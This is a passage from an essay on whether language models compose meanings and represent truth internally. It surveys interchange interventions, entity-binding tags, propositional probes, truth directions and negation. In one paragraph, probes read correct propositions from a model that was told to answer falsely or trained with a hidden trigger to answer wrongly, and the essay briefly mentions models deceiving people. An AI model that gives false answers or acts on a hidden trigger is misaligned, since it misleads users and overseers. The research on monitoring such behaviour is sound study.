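Davies thought that networks lacked syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" as a pattern of activity, and the pattern in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". He argued that a common cause would need a common property to trigger it, and these patterns have none. Budding replies that the patterns don't need to be identical. Language models give similar vectors to words with similar meanings, and this may be enough to send similar inputs down the same path.

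Budding may not need to weaken Davies's condition for single words. Like "bat", "coffee" starts with the same vector in every phrase (apart from position information that some models add), so the input seems to satisfy the original condition. Budding's weaker version is more useful for paraphrases, which can share a meaning without sharing any words. But words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors too, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee that a model processes two inputs in the same way.

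Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues ran in 2022 on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They changed weights in a middle layer so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the model used a single stored association for all the paraphrases. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the edited layer may not be where the model stores the fact.

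This result has a more basic problem as evidence about semantics. The edit changed what GPT-J treated as true, but "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has the same truth condition before and after. If the edit had instead changed the meaning of "the Eiffel Tower" so that it referred to the Colosseum, the model should also have changed its answers about the structure's height, age and builder. The experiment therefore supports causal systematicity for a fact, whereas a semantic theory requires it for the meanings of words.

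### An experiment with nine sentences

A three-by-three version of Evans's language can illustrate a test for words. The names are "Ada", "Ben" and "Cleo", and the predicates are "is a pilot", "is a swimmer" and "is a baker". The prompt describes which predicates apply to each person, then asks about each of the nine sentences. While the model processes the question, researchers replace the internal contribution of one word with that of another. They do this only in the question, because making the same swap in the description could cancel the effect.

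| Sentence | No change | "Ada" replaced by "Ben" | "Pilot" replaced by "swimmer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is a pilot | true | false | false |
| Ada is a swimmer | false | true | false |
| Ada is a baker | true | false | true |
| Ben is a pilot | false | false | true |
| Ben is a swimmer | true | true | true |
| Ben is a baker | false | false | false |
| Cleo is a pilot | true | true | true |
| Cleo is a swimmer | true | true | true |
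| Cleo is a baker | false | false | false |

If the model has a state for "Ada" that works as the compositional theory requires, replacing it should reverse the three verdicts about Ada and leave the other six unchanged. If the model has a list instead, changing the entry for "Ada is a pilot" should affect only the verdict on that sentence. In Davies's grid, cutting off Ada's row would destroy three answers but would not turn them into the right answers about Ben. An experiment that substitutes one state for another is therefore much less open to the nutrient objection than one that only deletes a state.

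Replacing "pilot" with "swimmer" in "Cleo is a pilot" changes the sentence's truth condition, but the sentence stays true because Cleo is both. Researchers could show the change by repeating the test with a description in which Cleo is a pilot but not a swimmer. There are six ways to replace one name with another and six ways to replace one predicate with another, so testing all 12 replacements on the nine sentences gives 108 predictions per description.

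The replacement has to be made at a later layer, after the model has begun to process the word. Replacing the first vector for "Ada" is the same as typing "Ben", and a lookup table would pass that test too. The new state should preferably come from a different sentence. If the state for "Ben" taken from "Ben is a baker" also works when it replaces the state for "Ada" in "Ada is a pilot", its contribution doesn't depend on the other words in the sentence. Davies doubted that networks could achieve this.

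### Interchange interventions

Researchers call such a substitution an interchange intervention. They can apply it to phrases and clauses as well as words, in the following way:

1. Write the semantic theory as a procedure with intermediate results. For "S and T", the procedure works out S, works out T, and combines them.
2. Guess which activations hold one of these results, such as the value of S.
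3. Run the model on two inputs, and copy those activations from one run into the other.
4. Let the altered run finish, and compare its answer with what the procedure would give if its own intermediate result had been swapped in the same way.

This test is demanding when the expected answer differs from both original answers. In the situation above, "Ben is a pilot and Ben is a swimmer" is false because of its first half, and "Ada is a pilot and Cleo is a baker" is false because of its second. If we copy the value of "Ada is a pilot" into the run on the sentence about Ben, the procedure combines two true halves, and the answer should become "true". Since both original answers were "false", the model could not produce "true" just by carrying over the answer from the other run.

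To test "Dan believes that Ada is a pilot", researchers could replace the model's internal state for "Ada is a pilot" with its state for "Cleo is a swimmer", where both sentences are true. The model's answer should change if Dan believes only one of them.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the method to entailment between sentences with several quantifiers and negations. They tested whether networks follow a procedure that works out how two sentences are related from how their parts are related. A network based on the small model BERT carried out parts of this procedure, while a simpler comparison network showed no such structure. This is some of the most direct evidence that a network can compute in the order a semantic theory prescribes. But Geiger and colleagues had trained the network on this task, so the result doesn't show that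 a model would learn the procedure from predicting ordinary text.

The method raises a worry similar to the one about Wright's pigeons, because researchers often have to search for a way to match activations with the steps of the procedure. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible matching can align any network with any algorithm. They also found matchings with perfect scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A convincing result therefore needs a simple matching, fixed in advance and tested on words not used to find it.

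### Two routes to the same answer

Someone who understands "the year in which the director of *Cape Fear* was born" can work out who the director is and then when he was born, or just remember the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for these two routes inside models. They used 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a film to its director to the director's year of birth, or from a word to its opposite to the opposite's Spanish translation. Each prompt gave ten examples of the whole task and then a new input.

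Models often failed to combine steps that they could do separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model got the combined question wrong when it had answered each step correctly. This table gives the results over four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Comparison | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
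| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which also reasons first | 49% to 18% |

OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its two models, and all of these models are well behind current ones. Models do better when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that some of the difficulty is in doing both steps before the first word of the answer, since a model that writes out the intermediate result can read it back.

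To see how models succeeded, Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the activations at each layer into words, mostly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite typically appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it went from a film to the director's year of birth, no trace of the director appeared. The model could answer correctly either way, and the visibility of the intermediate step had little to do with accuracy. It was more closely related to whether adding one fixed vector to the input's vector led close to the answer's vector. On tasks where it did, the model tended to go straight to the answer.

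The direct route is not strong evidence against a compositional semantics, although it resembles an entry in Evans's list. The prompts contained a film title and no words for "director" or "born", so the model had no phrase to interpret. People can also remember the answer to a familiar question and still understand the question. And a model might represent the director in a form that the decoding method misses, although Khandelwal and Pavlick report that interventions supported their findings. The study does cast doubt on any general claim that a model composes, or that it doesn't. The same 3-billion-parameter model composed on some tasks and not on others, and even adding 10 and doubling gave different decoding results from adding 100 and doubling.

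### Red cars, small elephants and alleged thieves

Adjectives are a better test of semantic composition because the way they combine with nouns affects which inferences are valid. A red car is a car and a red vehicle. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but not a small animal. An alleged thief may not be a thief. A theory that treated every adjective like "red", with the phrase applying to whatever is in both the adjective's set and the noun's set, would wrongly imply that a small elephant is a small animal and that an alleged thief is always a thief.

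Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' answers about such inferences with what a probe could read from their activations. They tested twelve models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Scores for the answers varied widely. On one set of inferences, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 before post-training and 18 after it. The probes did better than chance in every model. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably represent how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to use this in their answers.

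A simpler explanation for much of the variation may be that some models gave the same answer every time. On the set of inferences about red vehicles and small animals, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. If "yes" and "no" are right equally often, a model that always gives the same answer gets this score on the scale that Dhar and colleagues used. Three models also tied at exactly 78.49 on the set where Llama 2 did well before post-training. Always giving the more common answer would produce that score if it was right about 85% of the time. Llama 2's fall from 78 to 18 may therefore reflect a change in which answer it favoured, and is weak evidence about whether it lost or gained any understanding of adjectives.

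The probes are also weaker evidence of composition than they seem. Whether "small elephant" entails "small animal" depends largely on what kind of adjective "small" is and which inference is being tested. A probe could succeed using only those two facts, even if the model never combined "small" with "elephant". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the models use what the probes found. Researchers could test for this with an interchange intervention, copying the state for "alleged" into a run on "the convicted thief" and checking whether the model stops inferring that the person is a thief. The same state should also block the inferences from "convicted spy" to "spy" and from "convicted forger" to "forger", but should not affect sentences without the adjective.

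### Binding people to what is said of them

In the nine-sentence experiment, a model that has separate states for "Ada", "Ben", "pilot" and "swimmer" still needs to record who is which, because "Ada is a pilot and Ben is a swimmer" and "Ben is a pilot and Ada is a swimmer" contain the same words. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this problem in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using the Pythia and Llama families of open models, whose largest models then had 12 and 65 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

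Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large models add a vector to the activations for each name, as a tag, and a matching vector to the activations for whatever is paired with that name. These vectors don't depend on which person or country they mark. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the vectors and left everything else in place, the models answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, the reverse of what the prompt said. This is close to the test that Davies's conditions require, because the intervention changed the answers in the specific way the hypothesis predicted.

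The tags are also relevant to Wright's puzzle about the twenty-first clause. A mechanism that matches tags is separate from the states for particular names and predicates, and it works for all of them, as a rule of combination should. So a system can have a distinct state or process for the rule, even though Evans's definition of tacit knowledge did not allow for one. But the tags implement only part of the rule. They record which words belong together, and the model must still use that record to determine whether a sentence is true.

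In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Steinhardt and Stuart Russell then used the tags to read whole propositions from a model's activations. Probes detect names, occupations and other attributes, and a further step compares the tags to match each attribute to a name. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method recovers that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. They developed it on simple templates, and it also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their main model was a post-trained 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

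In some cases the probe recovered correct propositions when the model's answers were wrong. This happened when the prompt contained instructions to answer falsely, when the model had been trained to answer wrongly in response to a hidden trigger, and when gender stereotypes about jobs biased its answers. These cases are better examples of a readout failure than the adjective results, because the probe recovered a specific proposition that the prompt had stated and the answer contradicted.

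Such propositions have the simplest structure in the toy fragment, a name with a predicate, and the probes can recover only attributes from a list fixed in advance. A harder test would use "Greg is not a nurse", "Laura believes that Greg is a nurse" and "If Greg is a nurse, Laura is a physicist". All three link "Greg" with "nurse", but none entails that Greg is a nurse. If the probe output "Greg is a nurse" for all three, it would have detected which words go together, and researchers would still have to find where the model represents "not", "believes" and "if".

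## Does a model mark sentences internally as true or false?

Propositional probes can show that a model links Greg with nursing, but not whether it treats "Greg is a nurse" as true. To find out, researchers have looked for a separate internal state that marks whole sentences as true or false. They usually look for a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

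### What a state must do to represent truth

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of representation have largely converged. The information condition requires an internal state to reliably carry information about what it represents. The use condition requires the system's later processing to use that information, so that changing the state changes the system's behaviour in an intelligible way. For a truth marker, the first condition means that a probe can separate true from false sentences outside its training set. The second means that pushing the activation for a false sentence towards the "true" side makes the model treat the sentence as true.

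A state that tracks what most people believe could meet both conditions without representing truth. Nearly every simple true sentence is also a common belief, so a probe would sort such sentences well, and the model might rely on the state when answering true-or-false questions. For "Bulls hate the colour red", a common misconception, the probe would read the state as "true". We could say that the state represents truth and is wrong here, or that it represents popularity and is correct. As with the frog that responds to both flies and bees, we need a theory of what the state is supposed to track to decide between these descriptions.

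The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) makes the possibility of misrepresentation a third condition, because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition on the grounds that neither explains anything on its own. A standard of error is still useful in experiments. Once a theory supplies one, Millière and Buckner suggest checking the state whenever the model makes a mistake. If the model calls a true sentence false and the state also has the value for "false", researchers can switch the state to "true". If the model then answers correctly, the state probably caused the mistake.

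### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a state that works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most sentences on subjects where the model has probably learned the facts. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where true sentences also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy alone when they trained probes in 2023, and their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the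 probes had some training on other negated sentences.

Coherence requires the marks to be roughly consistent with one another, to survive rephrasing, and to extend to compound sentences. Theories of rational belief require coherence, and without it we couldn't say which view of the world the model held. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should get opposite marks, even if nobody knows which is true. However, many coherent states do not track truth. In the fragment about Ada and Ben, each of the sixteen situations gives a consistent set of truth values, and at most one is actual. A state that tracked what is true in a novel could be just as coherent.

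Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across all topics, from cities to numbers. This requirement is practical, because without uniformity researchers couldn't read off a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know. A model might track truth by different means in different domains, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that better tools could reveal uniformity where simple probes find none. Uniformity is not enough by itself, because a probe that detects the word "not" could work the same way on every topic without tracking truth.

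The use criterion requires the model to use the state as one would use a belief. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. But models also use many states that are not beliefs, such as those for grammatical number. It is also hard to predict how a belief should affect a model's answers without knowing the model's goals, since a model needs true beliefs to deceive people as well as to inform them.

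### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence to look for truth without telling the probe which sentences were true. They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, and training adjusted it to minimise this quantity:

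[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first part penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second part penalises indecision, because otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Inconsistency | Indecision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
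| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same total, so the method cannot determine which side of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, and described how conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" side.

The study covered six models, none larger than about 11 billion parameters. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five of them, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because it had trained on most of the test datasets. When the prompt contained wrong answers, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy did not fall.

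Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet the method's criterion perfectly. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question containing the letter "z", and the reverse to every other question. Both parts of the formula would then be zero for every question, although the probe would be detecting the letter rather than truth.

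The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each of a set of film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes perfectly detected which word had been added. When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

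The information about the reviews was still present in Chinchilla's activations, but it was less prominent than the added words. These results therefore show that coherence between "yes" and "no" is too weak a constraint to pick out a truth marker, not that models lack one.

### One direction or two?

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, again used labelled sentences but tested their probes on subjects and sentence structures that differed from the training data. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all now far behind the strongest models. Their simplest method subtracted the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones and used the result as the truth direction.

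In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were over 95% accurate on sentences about what Spanish words mean. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the words alone was right 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the probes, so wording does not explain the probes' success.

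Marks and Tegmark then tested whether a model uses a truth direction when it judges sentences. They showed the model a sentence about a Spanish word, added or subtracted the direction, and measured how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, because it was learned from geography and still changed verdicts about vocabulary.

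It is less clear that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text that made no factual claims, using the difference between likely and unlikely endings. Probes based on this direction sorted true from false sentences poorly overall, but in the same model the direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 when used to change the verdicts. In the Spanish sentences, truth and probability nearly always go together. A negated sentence, however, can be probable but false, because a model expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish sentences would help show whether the model's verdicts depend on truth or probability.

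The results for negation also count against the idea of a single direction. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false city sentences separated along one direction, and their negations along another at right angles to it. True and false "larger than" sentences separated in the opposite direction to "smaller than" sentences. Correspondingly, *How High Is 0.6?* lists an accuracy of 7% for a probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", so the probe misclassified almost every sentence. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 55%.

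Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in 2024, based on several open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They found two directions. A general truth direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated, while a polarity-dependent direction reverses under negation:

| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
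| Paris is in Spain | − | − |
| Paris is not in Spain | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + |

The two directions agree on every affirmative sentence, so training a probe only on such sentences does not favor the general direction over the polarity-dependent one. If the probe weights both equally, they cancel out on negated sentences and its accuracy there falls to chance. If it gives more weight to the polarity-dependent direction, it reverses the labels of negated sentences. This would explain why the early probes dropped to about 50% accuracy.

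The polarity-dependent direction is positive exactly when the sentence without "not" is true, so it might encode the truth value of the inner clause S, which a semantic theory needs to work out the truth value of "not S". Marks and Tegmark raised a less interesting possibility about their own results, that some direction tracks how closely two terms are associated, such as Beijing and China. Comparisons of numbers could help decide, because "Sixty is larger than fifty" and "Fifty is larger than sixty" contain the same two numbers but differ in truth value.

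### Larger models, later layers and harder sentences

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones in six subjects. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true sentence a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards gives 0. They counted any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar:

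| Model | Subjects with success, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after post-training | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the early failures came mainly from weak models rather than bad probes. They also checked that the probes did not create the pattern. On one subject, probes that scored a perfect 1.0 with the trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random.

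Some of the failures may have come from the choice of layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four post-trained Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and focused on Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on city sentences were nearly perfect on similar sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The polarity-dependent direction was dominant at layer 7 and about as strong as the general direction at layer 12, after which the general direction was dominant.

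Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, so they may have caught the model partway through its computation. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for the version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training, so its failures on two subjects might have disappeared a few layers later. The polarity-dependent direction appears before the general one, which gives some support to a compositional account, since the rule for "not" also requires the value of the inner clause before it can give the value of the whole sentence. To show that the general direction depends on the earlier one, researchers would have to change the polarity-dependent direction at layer 7 and see whether the general direction changed in later layers.

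Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes also beat chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", with better results for "and" in three subjects. A model could produce this result without distinguishing the two words. If it averaged its marks for the two parts, counting true as 1 and false as 0, true conjunctions would score 1 and false ones 0.5 or 0, while true disjunctions would score 1 or 0.5 and false ones 0. The probe would then have a perfect AUROC on each set. A stricter test would use sentences with one true part and one false part, and require higher scores for those with "or" than for those with "and".

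The truth directions that Poulis and colleagues found also worked less well as sentences took more steps to check. One task used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82, but probes trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on it. Probes also became much less accurate as arithmetic went from one operation to three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so the models may have failed to do the counting or arithmetic. If so, the results would show a limit on what these small models can work out, not that they use different markers for different subjects.

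Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Asking also made the directions more alike across tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. A model may therefore mark truth less consistently across tasks when it only reads a sentence than when it has to judge one. Poulis and colleagues also cite a proposal by Zhuofan Ying and colleagues (2026) that truth directions range from general to specific, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

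### How models process "not"

Several kinds of computation could produce a truth marker that handles negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how a model completes sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model might retrieve animals and suppress the amphibians, or it might form an internal state for "not an amphibian" that promotes alternatives such as "mammal".

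In a test of six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the models ranked the right completion above a wrong one 92% to 97% of the time without negation but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Yet adding "not" shifted the models' output towards the right completion in at least 95% of cases. Later layers pulled the output back towards words that commonly go with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Preventing tokens in those layers from drawing on the rest of the prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

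In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms, with construction more prominent. The model first carries information about "not" to the token for the negated concept. Middle layers then pass a combined state to the end of the prompt, and in over 80% of examples this state promotes words related to the negated phrase. For "not gas", it promotes "solid". Constructing such a state is closer to composition than suppressing a word is, but "It is not a gas" is true of everything that isn't a gas, including things less typical than a solid. Researchers could test whether the state also leads the model to accept unusual cases, such as a flame or a shadow.

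Yoon and colleagues found a different pattern with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They examined how four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters process these questions internally. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" changed the activation at the end of the prompt in much the same direction regardless of the topic. Subtracting this change restored the original answer ("Madrid" in this example) in up to 48.6% of cases. The change weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", strengthened the information that the answer should be a city, and promoted a default alternative such as "Paris".

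Yoon and colleagues argue that the models do not use the original answer to work out what to exclude. Their best evidence is that the more confident models had been in an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it. A system that applied a rule for "not" to a stored fact should exclude "Madrid" more firmly when it was surer of the fact. The two studies are compatible, since "not a gas" has a few obvious alternatives and "not the capital of Spain" has thousands. Both concern the next word a model produces, and the same model might process "not" differently when judging whether a sentence is true.

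In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such judgments directly, mainly in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated the test on others with up to 32 billion. A probe trained on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, although the proposed answers had not changed.

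To find out why, they gave the model the same input under different instructions and recorded how its activations differed. Most of the differences lay in a small set of directions, typically about eight. Jang and colleagues removed these directions from the probe, and its AUROC recovered to 0.802. The same procedure worked for judgments about whether one text entails another and whether a response is safe:

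| Negated question about | Original probe | After removing the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Entailment | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.480 | 0.891 |

Training the probe required labels, but finding the directions to remove did not. The corrected probe tracks whether the proposed answer is correct, however the question is phrased, so it marks the claim being judged rather than the model's reply. When a negated question led a model to contradict its earlier verdict, the corrected probe still agreed with the earlier verdict. The judgment was readable in intermediate layers, and most of the disruption appeared in later ones. This fits the idea that the model evaluates the claim before it determines how to express the result.

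### From truth values to truth conditions

A model that marked every sentence correctly as true or false would still give "Paris is in France" and "Snow is white" the same mark, although their truth conditions are unrelated. To represent a sentence's truth conditions, the model must mark it correctly in different situations, such as the sixteen in the fragment about Ada and Ben.

One way to test for this is to describe a situation in the prompt and see whether the mark on a sentence changes to fit. According to Poulis and colleagues, Stefan Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a sentence can change how a probe classifies that sentence. This sensitivity to context makes it harder to read off a model's stable beliefs, but it is necessary for truth conditions, provided that the mark shifts in the right cases. "Ada is a pilot and cannot swim" should change the mark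 on "every pilot is a swimmer" to false, but "Ada is a swimmer and not a pilot" should not.

A mark that was right in all sixteen situations would still depend on both the sentence and the situation. It would show that the model applies the right truth condition somewhere in its computation, but not that any state encodes that condition. To find such a state, researchers have to separate the sentence's contribution from the situation's.

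Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, did this with a much simpler system, a small neural network trained to play a communication game without any language. One half, the speaker, received a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and produced a message of 64 numbers. The other half, the listener, received the message and the unmarked scene, and had to identify the targets. People had described the same targets in English, with phrases like "all green objects that are not a triangle".

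Andreas and Klein wanted to know whether a message meant the same as an English description. The original scene couldn't show this, because good players pick out the same objects there, whether the message means "the green objects" or just lists the targets. So they kept the message fixed, gave the listener many other scenes, and recorded which objects it chose in each. They then worked out which objects the description picked out in those scenes and compared the results.

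The listener's choices matched the human descriptions for 92% of objects, and they matched in every sampled scene for 35% of messages. The figures were 74% and 5% under the assumption that a message just listed the original targets.

Andreas and Klein then looked for logical operations on the messages. They used pairs of messages whose tables matched a description and its negation to find a single linear transformation for "not", and tested it on new messages. They did the same for "and" and "or", with a transformation that combined two messages into one:

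| Operation | Objects correct | Whole scenes correct | Correct in every scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| And | 90% | 56% | 37% |
| Or | 92% | 54% | 19% |

The last column is the strictest, since one wrong object in one scene means the message and the description differ in meaning. The operations often failed by that standard, but they clearly captured something about negation that held across scenes. A transformation that only turned a mark for "true" into a mark for "false" could not have done this, because the right choice differed from object to object.

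Andreas and Klein left open what happens when several operations are applied in turn. A natural test is whether joining two messages with "and" and then negating the result produces the same table as negating each message and then joining them with "or". It should, because "not (A and B)" has the same truth condition as "not A or not B".

A similar experiment on a language model could use "Every pilot is a swimmer":

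1. Have the model process the sentence alone, and record the activation at the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark found evidence that Llama 2 13B stores information about a whole statement.
2. Write a prompt that describes one of the sixteen situations, then gives an unrelated sentence and asks whether it is true.
3. Put the recorded activation in place of the one at the end of the unrelated sentence, and block the model's access to that sentence's words.
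4. Repeat this for all sixteen situations, and compare the answers with the sentence's truth condition.

If the activation held only a truth value, the model should give the same answer in all sixteen situations. If it held the truth condition, the model should answer "true" in only the nine situations where the sentence is true, and a transformation for "not" learned from other sentences should reverse all sixteen answers.

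Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a language model does not have to fit a sentence into one vector, as the speaker in the game did. It can attend to earlier words as it processes later ones. Researchers could copy the activations for all the words instead of only those for the full stop. But the more they copied, and the earlier the layer they copied from, the closer they would come to giving the model the sentence itself.

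## What do errors on complex claims show?

A model that judges "every pilot is a swimmer" correctly may still misjudge "not every baker who admires a pilot is a swimmer". Some researchers conclude from such errors that the model never worked out the meaning of a sentence from its parts and only recognised familiar patterns. Whether they are right depends on how well a system that did compose meanings would judge such sentences.

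### Abilities that come in families

The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known version of the argument in 1988. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates it with "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands this sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this pattern systematicity. It is easy to explain in a system that works with symbols, which represents the first sentence as a relation with three terms, I(a, b, c), and so already has everything it needs for I(b, c, a). A neural network might represent the whole sentence as one pattern with no separate part for Ann, in which case understanding one sentence would not guarantee understanding the other.

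Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could list them and make no mistakes, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four. Millière and Buckner describe the result as a dilemma in which networks either fail to capture systematicity or merely implement a symbolic system. The second option is compatible with the claim that a model computes truth conditions, because a network that implemented the rules for "not" and "every" would be doing so.

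The argument from errors also assumes that a system which composes meanings can handle every recombination of parts it knows. This assumption is too strong. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that compositional representations do not guarantee systematicity even in symbolic systems. For example, a symbolic system with a rule that only "a" may come first in a relation could build I(a, b, c) from its parts but not I(b, a, c). Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such systems are possible, but point out that they need an extra restriction, whereas ordinary symbolic systems are systematic by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed exceptions such as idioms, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) notes. If a model handles some short sentences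 but fails on others that recombine the same parts, the failure is therefore good evidence against composition, but not proof.

Errors on long sentences are weaker evidence. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) separates two arguments in the 1988 paper. The argument from productivity assumes that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which nobody can check. The argument from systematicity needs only the fact that nobody understands a sentence without also understanding related ones. It predicts that anyone who understands a sentence will understand others of the same length and shape. A model that understood every sentence with two clauses and none with nine would fit that prediction.

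### A network trained to be systematic

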